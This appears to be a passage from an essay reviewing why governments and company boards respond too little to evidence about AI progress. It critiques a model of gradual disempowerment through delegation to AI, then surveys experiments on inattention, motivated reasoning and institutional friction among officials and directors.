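Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes the much bolder claim that policy myopia in governments reinforces itself after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. *Policy myopia* means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower dangers that are harder to see. Sahoo argues that each emergency takes money and experts away from long-range planning, governments leave more decisions to AI because it is faster, and officials who no longer make decisions lose the ability to challenge them. In Sahoo's model, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away without reform.

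This figure comes from assumptions. If *C* is people's capacity to make decisions and *D* is the share of decisions left to AI, then in years when the capacity goes unused,

next year's *C* = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09).

In Sahoo's equation, capacity falls by 17% a year if AI makes every decision, so only 6% remains after 15 years. The equation doesn't allow capacity to grow, so a government can't rebuild it by hiring or training people. Sahoo tries slower and faster rates of decline and treats the similar outcomes as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but capacity couldn't recover at any of these rates because the equation doesn't allow it.

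Sahoo bases the rates on earlier research, some of it oddly chosen. One source for the claim that people lose complex skills within months is a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

The only data Sahoo analyses are figures for US federal spending. By Sahoo's classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those figures imply a federal budget of about $175 billion in both years, but the actual budget was several trillion dollars, so at least some of them must be wrong. Even if spending on prevention did fall, that wouldn't show that officials had lost the ability to plan, or that AI had anything to do with it. Sahoo acknowledges that the case study covers a single country and that the rates are uncertain.

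The claim that emergencies use up the people who might prevent the next one is worth testing against personnel records. If it is right, the records should show planning staff leaving or changing jobs after a crisis and not returning.

### Are institutions only people's habits?

People write the rules, set the agendas and appoint the committees, so a sceptic can argue that friction is just their inattention or motives built into the institution. If AI never appears on a board's agenda, for example, the chair may not have thought of it or may prefer not to discuss it.

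Supporters of the theory accept part of this. Jones and colleagues count the limits of human attention among the costs of making decisions. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) showed in simulations that uneven attention is enough to make policy move in jumps, and that institutional limits make the pattern more extreme. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, compared several countries and suggested that the general pattern probably comes from how people and organisations handle information, while differences between countries match their formal institutions. A jump in a budget is therefore weak evidence that an institution held back people who already wanted to act.

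A rule can outlast the reasons for it. The founders of a legislature may have required two separate votes because they distrusted haste, and the requirement still slows down a member who has good reason to hurry. Researchers can test how much the rules matter by looking at what happens when the people change and the rules stay the same. Baumgartner and Epp found jumps in 10.12% of budget items in a new president's first budget year and 10.04% in other years. New presidents bring new beliefs and motives, so the similar rates favour the institutional view, though members of Congress also shape the budget and most of them stay on.

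The reverse comparison keeps the people the same and changes the rules. A president can issue an executive order alone but needs Congress to pass a law. Executive orders had a kurtosis of 9.8, compared with 23.8 for laws, as the theory predicts. The comparison is imperfect because Congress's involvement in laws means the people aren't quite the same. The city trials control for this better, since the same city often kept one successful message and dropped another, depending on whether the city already had a routine for sending it.

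Institutional problems also call for different remedies. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies agree in advance on "if-then" triggers, so that controls tighten automatically when AI reaches a certain capability or causes certain incidents. In the threshold example, the legislature could bargain hard once, in the first year, and then respond to each later unit of need with little further effort. Triggers would help officials who accept the evidence but can't assemble a majority every time. They would help less with motivated reasoning, because people who dislike the conclusion could dispute whether AI had reached the trigger. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal.

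### Accurate beliefs without action

If directors privately understand the trend and think acting now is worthwhile, yet still don't act, that would support only the institutional view. Inattentive directors wouldn't know the trend, and directors who didn't want to believe it would have found reasons to doubt it. Directors who are sensibly waiting could know the trend, but they wouldn't think acting now is worthwhile.

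A researcher has to measure private beliefs because politicians and directors choose their public statements with voters, colleagues and shareholders in mind. The researcher could ask each board member in confidence how fast AI will improve and whether the company should act this year, and then track what the board does.

Institutional causes can explain inaction only if the people who hold the belief also have enough combined power to act. If nine of eleven directors privately want a plan but the board never votes on one, the way the board works has probably stopped them. If only four want one, the cause is disagreement among the directors. Disagreement also explains part of the delay over Social Security, since Republicans had their own arguments against expansion.

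Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI. The national security practitioners who rated the risk of an AI catastrophe above their own limit were separate professionals, and their answers don't show what decision-makers believed. The city staff had more control over what happened next, but they controlled only letters and emails.

A researcher who found nine directors in favour but no vote would also need to ask them what they think their colleagues believe. If each thinks she is in the minority, they may all be keeping quiet because they have misjudged one another, and showing them the private survey results might be enough to produce a vote.

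## How experiments tell inattention from motivated reasoning

A confidential survey could reveal what directors believe about AI, but not how they came to believe it. A director who has read very little about AI and one who dislikes the prospect of continued progress may both report that progress is about to slow. Giving them new evidence and seeing how they respond is not enough to identify bias, because a well-informed director with no stake in the answer can respond exactly as the biased one does.

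### One response, several causes

The director whose company's plan works only if AI progress levels off had a motive to doubt that progress would continue. Because of that motive, she put the chance of continued progress at only 46% after six rises in the quarterly score, when Bayes' rule called for 74%. After a quarter without a rise, she lowered her estimate to 15%.

Another director might also start at 20% but have no stake in the matter. He puts the chance of a rise at 95.4% if the pace is holding and 77.7% if progress is levelling off, instead of 90% and 60%. For him, a rise has a likelihood ratio of 0.954 / 0.777 ≈ 1.23, and a quarter without one has a ratio of 0.046 / 0.223 ≈ 0.21. He also reaches 46% after six rises, then falls to 15% after a quarter without one. His estimates will match hers whatever the scores do. His figures may also be reasonable, because scores could keep rising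 for a while after real progress has slowed if companies train their models with popular tests in mind.

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little shows that the problem is general. In a standard model, anyone who wants to reach a particular conclusion has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no such wish who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Following people for longer or asking them about more subjects doesn't help tell the two apart. Showing that a rational person could have reached the same beliefs doesn't clear someone of bias either.

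Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, find that much of the research on climate opinion can't distinguish motivated reasoning from differences in which sources people trust. A sceptic who rejects a scientific report but accepts an article about a "climate hoax" may be protecting his opinion, or he may sincerely distrust scientists and trust the newspaper.

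Even when a message backfires, motivated reasoning may not be the cause. In one experiment that Druckman and McGrath describe, Republicans read one of eight messages from a former congressman urging action on the climate. None raised their support for action, and three lowered it. But it can be sensible for listeners to do the opposite of what a speaker advises if they think he is well informed but has interests opposed to theirs. If an AI company tells a director that its product will soon replace her staff, she might likewise treat the forecast as advertising.

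Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. They think the difference between motivated reasoning and seeking the truth matters for anyone trying to change minds. People who want a particular answer need some reason to stop wanting it, while people who want the truth need evidence from a source they find credible.

### Changing one thing at a time

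To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to change something about a person's situation and see how the person responds. The table lists five such changes and what each explanation predicts if it is the only reason people respond too little.

| Change | Costly attention | Motivated reasoning | Institutional friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the information quicker to read | Beliefs become more accurate, whether or not the conclusion is welcome | Beliefs change little if the conclusion is unwelcome | Beliefs were already accurate, and people still don't act |
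| Pay for accurate answers | People read for longer and make fewer mistakes | Mistakes shrink if the payment is worth more than the comforting belief | People still don't act |
| Reverse which answer is welcome | Mistakes keep their direction | Mistakes change direction | Nothing changes |
| Offer free information that people can decline | People accept it if it is short and useful | People decline it more often when they expect bad news | People accept it and still don't act |
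| Record people's beliefs, then give them authority to act | They still don't act, because they underestimate the trend | They still don't act, because they have explained the trend away | They act, though their beliefs are the same |

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. A shorter briefing can fail because it is still too long, so its failure doesn't show that readers had a motive to ignore it. Answers that stay wrong despite large payments aren't clear evidence of a motive either, because such payments hardly improved the answers of the students in Nairobi, who had no obvious reason to prefer the wrong ones.

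Changing which answer people want to be true is more informative, because neither a lack of time nor bad arithmetic should make their mistakes change direction when the answer they want changes. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree a test must manipulate the motive itself, but argues that no research on party loyalty has yet done so cleanly.

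A person can also be both inattentive and motivated. A director who expects an AI report to threaten her plan may leave it at the bottom of the pile and later say, truthfully, that she had no time to read it. In Bronnikov's model of this, people who want a particular conclusion choose what information to acquire. So finding that directors haven't read about AI doesn't rule out motive. A researcher would need to know whether they also skipped reports of the same length that contained good news.

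Another approach is to compare people who think carefully with people who don't. If people mainly use their intelligence to defend what they want to believe, careful thinkers should be more biased. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) found little evidence of this in politics. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking had beliefs closer to what Bayes' rule required, which suggests that many errors come from too little thought. But careful thinkers differ from other people in many ways, and Cefala and colleagues found more bias among educated people on questions about science.

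### News from which nobody can learn

Thaler avoids the problem of different starting beliefs by giving people messages that contain no useful evidence about what he asks them to judge. In one question, he tells them that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asks them for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency.

Suppose a Republican answers 60. The scoring rewards her for giving her median, the figure she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A computer then randomly picks either "True News", which always sends correct messages, or "Fake News", which always sends wrong ones. She reads that the answer is greater than 60 and has to estimate the probability that this message came from True News.

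She can't learn anything about the source from the message. True News would send it if the answer were above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 60. She has already said that these are equally likely, so

probability of "greater" from True News = probability of "greater" from Fake News = ½.

The likelihood ratio is 1, and it would also be 1 if the message had been "less". Whatever she believed about crime beforehand is already in her median, so it can't justify trusting one message more than the other. If she still finds "greater" more believable, she is leaning towards the conclusion that crime rose under a Democratic president. (The true rate was 53, so in this case the message came from Fake News.)

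Inattention doesn't predict such a lean either. A careless participant might click on any probability, which would make the answers noisier, but she has no reason to click on higher ones when the message suits her party.

Thaler recruited 1,387 Americans through an online marketplace in June 2018 and analysed the 987 who passed attention and comprehension checks. The 9-point gap in trust between messages that suited a participant's party and messages that didn't was clear on eight of the nine political topics taken separately. People trusted welcome political news 3.7 points more, and unwelcome political news 4.8 points less, than news on neutral questions such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. A second experiment with new participants a year later confirmed the main results.

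People also spent almost the same time on welcome news (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome news (14.8 seconds), so they weren't simply skipping what they disliked. Time is a rough measure of attention, since someone can spend that time looking for a reason to disbelieve the message, but that would itself be motivated reasoning.

Some participants might have guessed in their party's favor to show loyalty, without believing their guesses. Thaler let half of them revise their guesses, and they revised toward a message more readily when it suited their party. Someone who only wanted to show loyalty could have done so with her first guess, and would have had no reason to move it further.

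However, biased answers lost participants very little money. A participant who thought the probability was 50% but answered 60% lost an expected one point out of 100, worth about a cent. People might be more careful with a company's money, although the results from Nairobi give little reason to expect much improvement.

Nobody seems to have used this method to study beliefs about AI, but it would be easy to adapt. A researcher could ask directors to guess the share of tasks that the best AI system completes on a software engineering test, then tell them that the answer is higher or lower than their guess. If directors of software companies trust "lower" more than "higher", and directors of chip makers do the opposite, inattention can't explain the difference.

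### Learning one's side before the facts

Real news is rarely a statement that the truth is above or below one's guess. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses ordinary political information and changes only its order. The order of two facts shouldn't affect a person's final belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihood ratios, and 1.5 × 2 equals 2 × 1.5. The order can matter if the first fact gives the person a motive that affects how she reads the second.

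In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could choose which party appeared to be in favour without saying anything false. Endorsement by a participant's own party, rather than the other party, raised support by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of reading an argument for the proposal rather than one against it. The endorsement had no more effect when people saw it before the argument than when they saw it afterwards, as we would expect if they were using the party as a guide to what they would like rather than following it out of blind loyalty.

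Participants in the second study, also about 1,500 people, were told to write an argument for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side after reading the facts, support was about 7 points higher for people assigned to argue for the proposal than for people assigned to argue against it. Among those who learned their side beforehand, the gap was almost 12 points. How strongly people identified with their party made little difference in either study.

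In an unplanned analysis, Little and Nunnari found that about half of the extra gap appeared while participants were still reading. Participants were also more likely to use a fact that helped their side if they already knew their side when they read it. So the participants' task may have directed their attention.

This test separates inattention from motivated reasoning less clearly than Thaler's, because participants could earn a bonus for a persuasive argument. It would make sense for someone with limited attention to focus on the facts that helped her argument. If she then forgot how selectively she had read, she would end up biased even if she never cared which side was right.

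Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians may be more prone to bias than voters because they spend so much time arguing. This fits the finding that the Danish councillors became more biased when they had to justify their answers. As a simple precaution, boards could let directors read the evidence on AI before anyone asks them to defend the current strategy.

### The same mistake with and without an excuse

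Motive can also produce errors that look like poor arithmetic. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) compares how people handle a problem when a mistake would help them and when it wouldn't. Suppose someone must add several numbers to find out how much a charity will receive if she gives up some money. If her total is too low, she has an excuse to keep the money. Giving her the same sum when she has no selfish reason to get it wrong shows whether she can add.

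Exley and Kessler found that people made addition errors when the errors could justify selfish behaviour, and that these errors disappeared when the selfish motive did. The people evidently could add, so an observer who saw them only when they had a selfish motive would have wrongly blamed their ability. In an early version of the paper, they reported that standard attempts to correct biases didn't remove the errors. A 2022 version reports three sets of experiments with 5,432 people.

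On harder problems, the motive could make a bias worse or better. One such bias was *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent, such as counting five AI test scores that always rise together as five separate results. An investor who hopes for rapid progress may overlook the overlap, while a director whose business is under threat may notice it at once. She would be right about the overlap, but she might not look as hard for flaws in evidence that progress is slowing.

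These experiments make mistakes about exponential growth harder to interpret. The Swiss students had nothing to gain from underestimating infections, so motive is an unlikely explanation for their errors. But a software executive who underestimates how fast AI will improve may be bad at compounding or may prefer a low answer. To find out which, a researcher could give her the same numbers twice, once as AI progress and once as the growth of bacteria in a dish. If she gets the bacteria right but consistently underestimates AI progress, teaching her about compounding is unlikely to help.

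### What managers did with their own money

Laboratory experiments can isolate a motive, but the stakes are small. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at what people in finance did with their own homes before the US housing crash. If the industry knew a crash was coming and sold mortgage securities anyway for the bonuses, as many people suspect, its staff should at least have protected themselves.

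The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the early 2006 attendance list of the largest conference on securitisation, the business of packaging loans into securities. They compared these managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

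Cheng and colleagues focused mainly on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes, since people often buy a first home because they are starting a family. The table shows the number of such purchases per 100 homeowners.

| Year | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more than the analysts and the lawyers in all three years. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, only the 2005 gap with the analysts was clearly larger than chance would produce. The managers were no quicker to sell before the crash. Their aggressive buying was more pronounced in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York. From 2000 to 2010, their estimated return was 4.5 percentage points below the analysts', and 2.7 of those points came from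 the timing and location of their purchases and sales. The difference in returns between the managers and the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The managers may just have been spending their bonuses, since their incomes had also risen by more than a third, though the analysts had received smaller rises too. If the managers had known that their high incomes were about to end, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes than the other groups did, and there was little sign of that.

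These results count against the theory that managers saw the crash coming and kept quiet to protect their jobs. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between the possible reasons managers were unaware of the bubble, and that someone who used all the available information rationally might have missed it too. The researchers also couldn't see whether managers had bet against housing in other ways.

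One comparison hints at motivated reasoning. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse on their own homes than managers who bought the securities for investors, with trading decisions that cost them about 6 percentage points more. Inattention alone doesn't obviously explain why the sellers did worse. They had spent years arguing for mortgages, and Little and Nunnari's second study suggests that arguing for something can make a person believe it. But the selling jobs may also have attracted people who were already optimistic.

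A similar study of AI would need data on private decisions that depend on how fast AI improves. Directors' trades in their own company's shares may be affected by loyalty, which is why Cheng and colleagues avoided that kind of evidence. A director's other investments would be more revealing, if she agreed to disclose them.

### A possible experiment with directors

A researcher could test several explanations at once by giving directors a short case about an imaginary company. All the cases would describe the same AI progress over the past five years, but chance would decide three other features:

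- **Format.** Half of the directors see a chart of rising test scores. The other half see a record of which of 20 tasks AI could do in each year.
- **Stakes.** Half read about a company that will gain $200 million if AI keeps improving at its present pace. The other half read about one that will lose $200 million.
- **Authority.** Half can approve a $10 million plan to prepare for AI on their own. The other half can only propose it to a committee and must defend it there.

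After reading the evidence, each director estimates how much AI has improved and what it will be able to do in two years. She learns whether she can decide alone only after giving these estimates. If she knew earlier that she could, she might read more carefully because her answer would matter more, and directors could then act differently because of how carefully they had read.

| Explanation | Chart or task record | Gain or loss | Alone or through a committee |
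|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attention | The easier format improves estimates equally for both companies | Estimates are the same | Decisions are the same |
| Motivated reasoning | Format matters more when the company would lose | Estimates are lower when the company would lose | Decisions are the same |
| Institutional friction | Estimates are the same | Estimates are the same | Estimates are the same, but more directors go ahead when they can decide alone |
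| Reasonable waiting | Estimates are the same if both formats are clear | Estimates are the same | Most directors wait in both cases if delay costs little |

Motivated reasoning predicts that format will have a larger effect for the losing company, because a noisy chart leaves more room for doubt than a list of completed tasks. Evidence from politics suggests that room for doubt matters. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied a British survey that was under way when a video emerged in the "Partygate" scandal, about gatherings in government buildings during the pandemic. After it emerged, even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower. Onishi argues that people have little scope for motivated reasoning when both the evidence and who is responsible are clear.

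Directors might respond differently to the two formats even if they paid equal attention to both. In the lake experiment, people misjudged gradual change even when a trend line made it easy to see. The researcher should therefore ask directors afterwards what the evidence contained. If both groups remember it equally well but still disagree about how much AI has improved, they probably read the evidence but perceived it differently.

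The researcher could also identify reasonable waiting by asking directors how much of the plan's benefit would be lost by waiting a year. Waiting is consistent with an answer of 10%, but if a director answers 60%, believes the forecast and still waits, the decision needs another explanation.

The weakest part of the design is the imaginary company, because few directors will care much whether it makes money. Using their real companies would give them a real motive, but a software director and a chip-company director know different things about AI, so the researcher again couldn't separate the effects of motive and knowledge. A reasonable compromise might be to ask some directors to prepare a defence of the imaginary company's strategy before they read the evidence.

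The number of directors needed depends on how large an effect the researcher expects. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A common rule is that

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*².

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, rounded up. With that many people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

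The two groups in the lake experiment differed by 0.40 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take 100 directors per group (16 / 0.16). Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take 400 per group, or 800 in total. If about half of directors would go ahead with the plan, an effect of 0.2 is a change of 10 percentage points. The same 800 directors can be used for all three comparisons, because each director sees one format, one company and one kind of authority.

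Testing whether format matters more when the company would lose takes many more people, because it means comparing two differences. If the effect of format is 0.4 for one company and 0.2 for the other, detecting the gap of 0.2 requires about 3,200 directors, four times as many as detecting a simple difference of the same size. PwC's survey reached about 600 and BCG's reached 274. With 600, a researcher could detect a simple difference of about 0.23, but a gap between two differences would have to be about 0.46.

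Showing each director both companies would make better use of a small sample. If directors' two estimates correlate at 0.5, the total needed to detect an effect of 0.2 falls to 16 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.04 = 200. But a director who sees the same evidence twice may guess the purpose and deliberately give matching answers. The researcher could check for this by analysing only the first company each director saw, though with 200 directors that check could not reliably detect an effect much smaller than 0.4.

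## What happens when officials are given better information

Several researchers have given public officials better information and recorded what they did with it, but nobody seems to have run such an experiment with board directors. If the main obstacle is the time and effort it takes to follow the evidence, the information should have changed the officials' beliefs and, in turn, their choices.

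Some studies measured only whether officials looked at the information, while others measured whether they believed it or acted on it. Officials often looked at the information, or even believed it, without acting on it.

### Making a programme's impact easier to see

Toma and Bell asked 191 US federal employees to put a price on hypothetical programmes. They told the employees how many people each programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only an early step towards it. Suppose a programme reaches a million people for a year and gets an extra 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a health group, and one in 100 of those extra clickers joins. Its impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years.

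Some versions of a programme had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest one. Toma and Bell measured the *elasticity* of valuations with respect to impact, which is the percentage change in valuation when impact rises by 1%. If the elasticity is *e*, a programme with 1,000 times the impact gets a valuation 1,000^*e* times as high.

| How employees saw the programme | Elasticity | Valuation of a programme with 1,000 times the impact |
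|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | About 10 times as high |
| With the yearly cost per person affected | 0.53 | About 40 times as high |
| Beside another version of the same programme | 0.59 | About 60 times as high |
| If valuations had kept pace with impact | 1 | 1,000 times as high |

The Office of Evaluation Sciences describes the first result as a 33% rise in valuation when impact doubles. That is slightly too high, because an elasticity converts directly to a percentage only for small changes. When impact doubles, valuation rises by about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26).

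An official may have good reasons not to value a programme in proportion to its impact. Launching any new programme might help her career, for example, whatever its size. But the decision aids added no facts and did nothing for anyone's career, so preferences can't explain the whole shortfall. In a simplified version of Toma and Bell's model,

elasticity = λ × *w*,

where *w* is the weight that an employee wants to give impact and λ is the share of a change in impact that she takes in. If the side-by-side comparison changed only λ, which can't exceed 1, then *w* was at least 0.59. Without the comparison, λ was at most 0.33 / 0.59, or about 0.56. Difficulty would then have removed at least 44% of the response that the employees themselves wanted to give.

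The comparison may also have changed *w* by leading employees to think that the difference between the two versions should matter. They reliably valued the better version more, but the size of the gap between the versions affected their valuations less. Both aids worked mainly by lowering the valuations of weak programmes. A clearer briefing on AI could likewise make a board less impressed by some of what it reads.

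The employees seem to have needed a method for turning several numbers into one judgement, much like the people who misjudged exponential growth. Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since those who took longer over their answers were no more sensitive to impact. Those who judged programmes in their own policy area were more sensitive. The employees' later unaided answers were no better, so the aids hadn't taught them a method. A board that wanted this kind of help would need it in every set of papers.

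These valuations were hypothetical and came from the 13% of invited employees who completed the survey. Toma and Bell had found many of these respondents through colleagues who work with evidence. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* adds that the experiment captured first impressions and left out political considerations, which may matter a great deal in real funding decisions.

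### Responding more without judging better

Officials can also respond strongly to the wrong features of the evidence. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 US local officials tables that compared two imaginary programmes on up to 15 features. The officials chose which programme, if either, they would recommend. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. A favourable political context added 8.9 points compared with an unfavourable one, and the chance to use existing procedures added 5.4.

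The quality of the research made little difference to officials. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and raising the number of participants from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Officials also thought programmes with large effects had better evidence behind them when the research methods were the same.

Wording mattered much more. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table showed the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points. If an AI system's score on a test goes from 20% to 30%, the writer of a briefing can truthfully call this a rise of ten points or a rise of 50%. A board would probably respond more strongly to the second version, even though it contains no more information about whether the test was any good.

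In earlier trials, Spohn and colleagues found no consistent difference in choices between tables with fewer than ten features and tables with more than twenty. This suggests that the result probably isn't due to officials looking only at the most striking of the 15 features in each table. The sample is a more serious concern, because only 0.7% of the officials they emailed took part, and only 2.5% of participants held elected office.

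Elected officials paid more attention to the quality of evidence in a simpler experiment. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how researchers gave 232 mayors, councillors and other local politicians either strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. The strong evidence came from several large studies, and the weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Quality may have counted for more because these politicians didn't have to weigh a large effect in a poor study against a small effect in a good one.

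### Officials who change their minds

In the first of two experiments in *How Research Affects Policy*, 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then learn what a study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and more for larger studies.

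On average, officials who saw the result moved their estimates towards it, but about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. The researchers couldn't say how far each official should have moved, because they had asked only for a best guess, not how sure the official was of it. An official with good reason to be confident might have been right not to change their estimate. The officials didn't favour results that confirmed their earlier views or made the programme look good, although the experiment could have missed a small bias.

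Evidence also changed minds on questions that divide American parties. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed US local and state policymakers about three policy debates and showed them established expert findings. Their beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence, whether the findings were more welcome to Republicans or to Democrats. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code on his data and got almost exactly the same results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but they didn't test whether other policymakers would respond the same way.

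Lee's result seems to conflict with the Danish experiments, in which councillors misread figures that contradicted their views on private care. Both can be true, because people can change their views in response to unwelcome evidence, but by too little, as did the director whose company's plan depended on AI levelling off. Lee's finding counts against the idea that politicians reject such evidence outright, but they could still be moderately biased against it.

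### Bad news about one's own programme

Policymakers may find it harder to accept evidence that something they already do has failed. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) starts with a real failure of this kind. Many US states offer parents small payments for opening a college savings account. Briscese and List helped Illinois test this with a pilot of 7,500 emails. A quarter of the emails offered no money, and the rest offered $10, $50 or $100. Four people opened accounts, and a further 150,000 emails led to 21 more.

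Before a national conference of state treasury staff, 143 officials forecast the pilot's results. On average they expected 5% of the people who were offered no money, or about 94 people, to open an account, but only one did. Half the officials then saw the results, and all 143 forecast the larger trial, with a chance of a $25 voucher for accuracy. Those who had seen the results lowered their forecasts sharply. When they divided an imaginary $100,000, they also gave less to expanding or repeating the scheme and more to testing other ideas.

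Officials accepted bad news about a kind of payment programme that many of them ran. How much the results changed an official's general opinion of such payments seemed to depend on whether her organisation often used them. An official whose organisation did might have been defending her own work, or might have known of other evidence in its favour.

The officials who saw the disappointing results may also have become less interested in running experiments. They rated their interest in joining a research partnership at 60%, compared with 67% among the others, and 4% of them clicked on links about policy experiments, compared with 11% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, and with about 70 officials in each group, the gap in clicks is about five people.

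If the effect is real, officials may have had a sensible reason to lose interest. When Briscese and List showed the same results to members of the public, their trust in the agency's competence and integrity fell. An official who expects that reaction could fully believe an evaluation that found failure and still prefer not to commission another. A company's managers might also prefer not to commission another study after one finds that AI could replace their main product.

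Briscese and List (2026) have planned a follow-up, under the same title, to test these possibilities separately. Some officials will see another disappointing result on its own, and others will see it with an explanation of why the study is reliable. If officials lose interest because they doubt the study, the explanation should help keep them interested. The researchers will also ask about fear of public criticism, and let officials divide lottery tickets between two prizes, free help with an evaluation and a $1,000 donation to charity.

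### Information that legislators don't open

In most of these experiments, officials had already agreed to take part when they saw the evidence. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tested what happens when legislators have to open the evidence themselves. Earlier surveys had found that US legislators often misjudge what their constituents want. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of opinion in their own districts. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second.

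The information was free and concerned the voters who decide whether a legislator keeps her job. Rational inattention predicts more interest when more is at stake, so the low figures are hard for it to explain, but only if the legislators knew they might be wrong. A legislator who is confident that she understands her district has little reason to look, however short the report is. The opening rate does not show whether she ignored the invitation for this reason, because she receives hundreds like it, or because she suspected that her voters disagreed with her.

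Legislators who did open the dashboard were no more accurate about their constituents afterwards. Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist facts, but so few opened the dashboard that an improvement would have been hard to detect. If it improved accuracy by 0.4 standard deviations among the 11% who opened it, the average gain among everyone invited would be 0.044 standard deviations. By the rule that each group needs 16 / *d*² people, detecting a gain that small would take about 8,300 legislators per group, which is more than there are state legislators in the country.

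### When one person can act on the evidence

The second experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* measured whether research changed officials' decisions. From 1,818 Brazilian mayors due to attend a convention in the capital, the researchers randomly chose 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session on research about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their municipality was sending such letters.

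Attending the session raised a municipality's chance of using the letters by 10 percentage points. Among municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% used them. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, the average gain across all those invited was only about 4 points. Information can work well on the officials it reaches and still change little overall, so a government that wants to inform its officials also has to plan how to reach them.

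The session may have worked partly by reminding mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem. A reminder alone might also have led them to use other methods more, but the researchers found no rise in financial incentives for taxpayers. They couldn't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

These results are much more encouraging than those from the US city departments that dropped successful new letters. One likely reason is that Brazilian mayors personally control much of what their municipalities do, and a reminder letter is cheap and simple. Mayors who couldn't run again were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so the hope of winning votes doesn't seem to have been necessary.

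The political scientist Adam Zelizer found that briefing US state legislators on pending bills made them more likely to co-sponsor those bills. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the effect spread to legislators who shared an office with those he briefed.

In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan group of legislators discussed randomly selected bills. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023) reanalysed the data and confirmed his main results. The information from these discussions changed what individual legislators did: a discussed bill gained more co-sponsors from both parties. But it was no more likely to pass, as we would expect if passage depends mostly on people who did not take part in the discussion.

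### Telling legislators about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports one of the few field experiments on how politicians respond to information about AI. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar.

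Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the emails about the think tank. These increases are relative, so if 5% of legislators had responded to the emails about the think tank, for example, 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to a story.

Stories did not do clearly better than fact sheets, though we might expect them to if technical difficulty were keeping legislators away from AI. But legislators decide whether to click before they find out how hard the fact sheet is. Differences between states fit the attention account better. In a later summary, Schiff and Schiff report that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were also more likely to respond.

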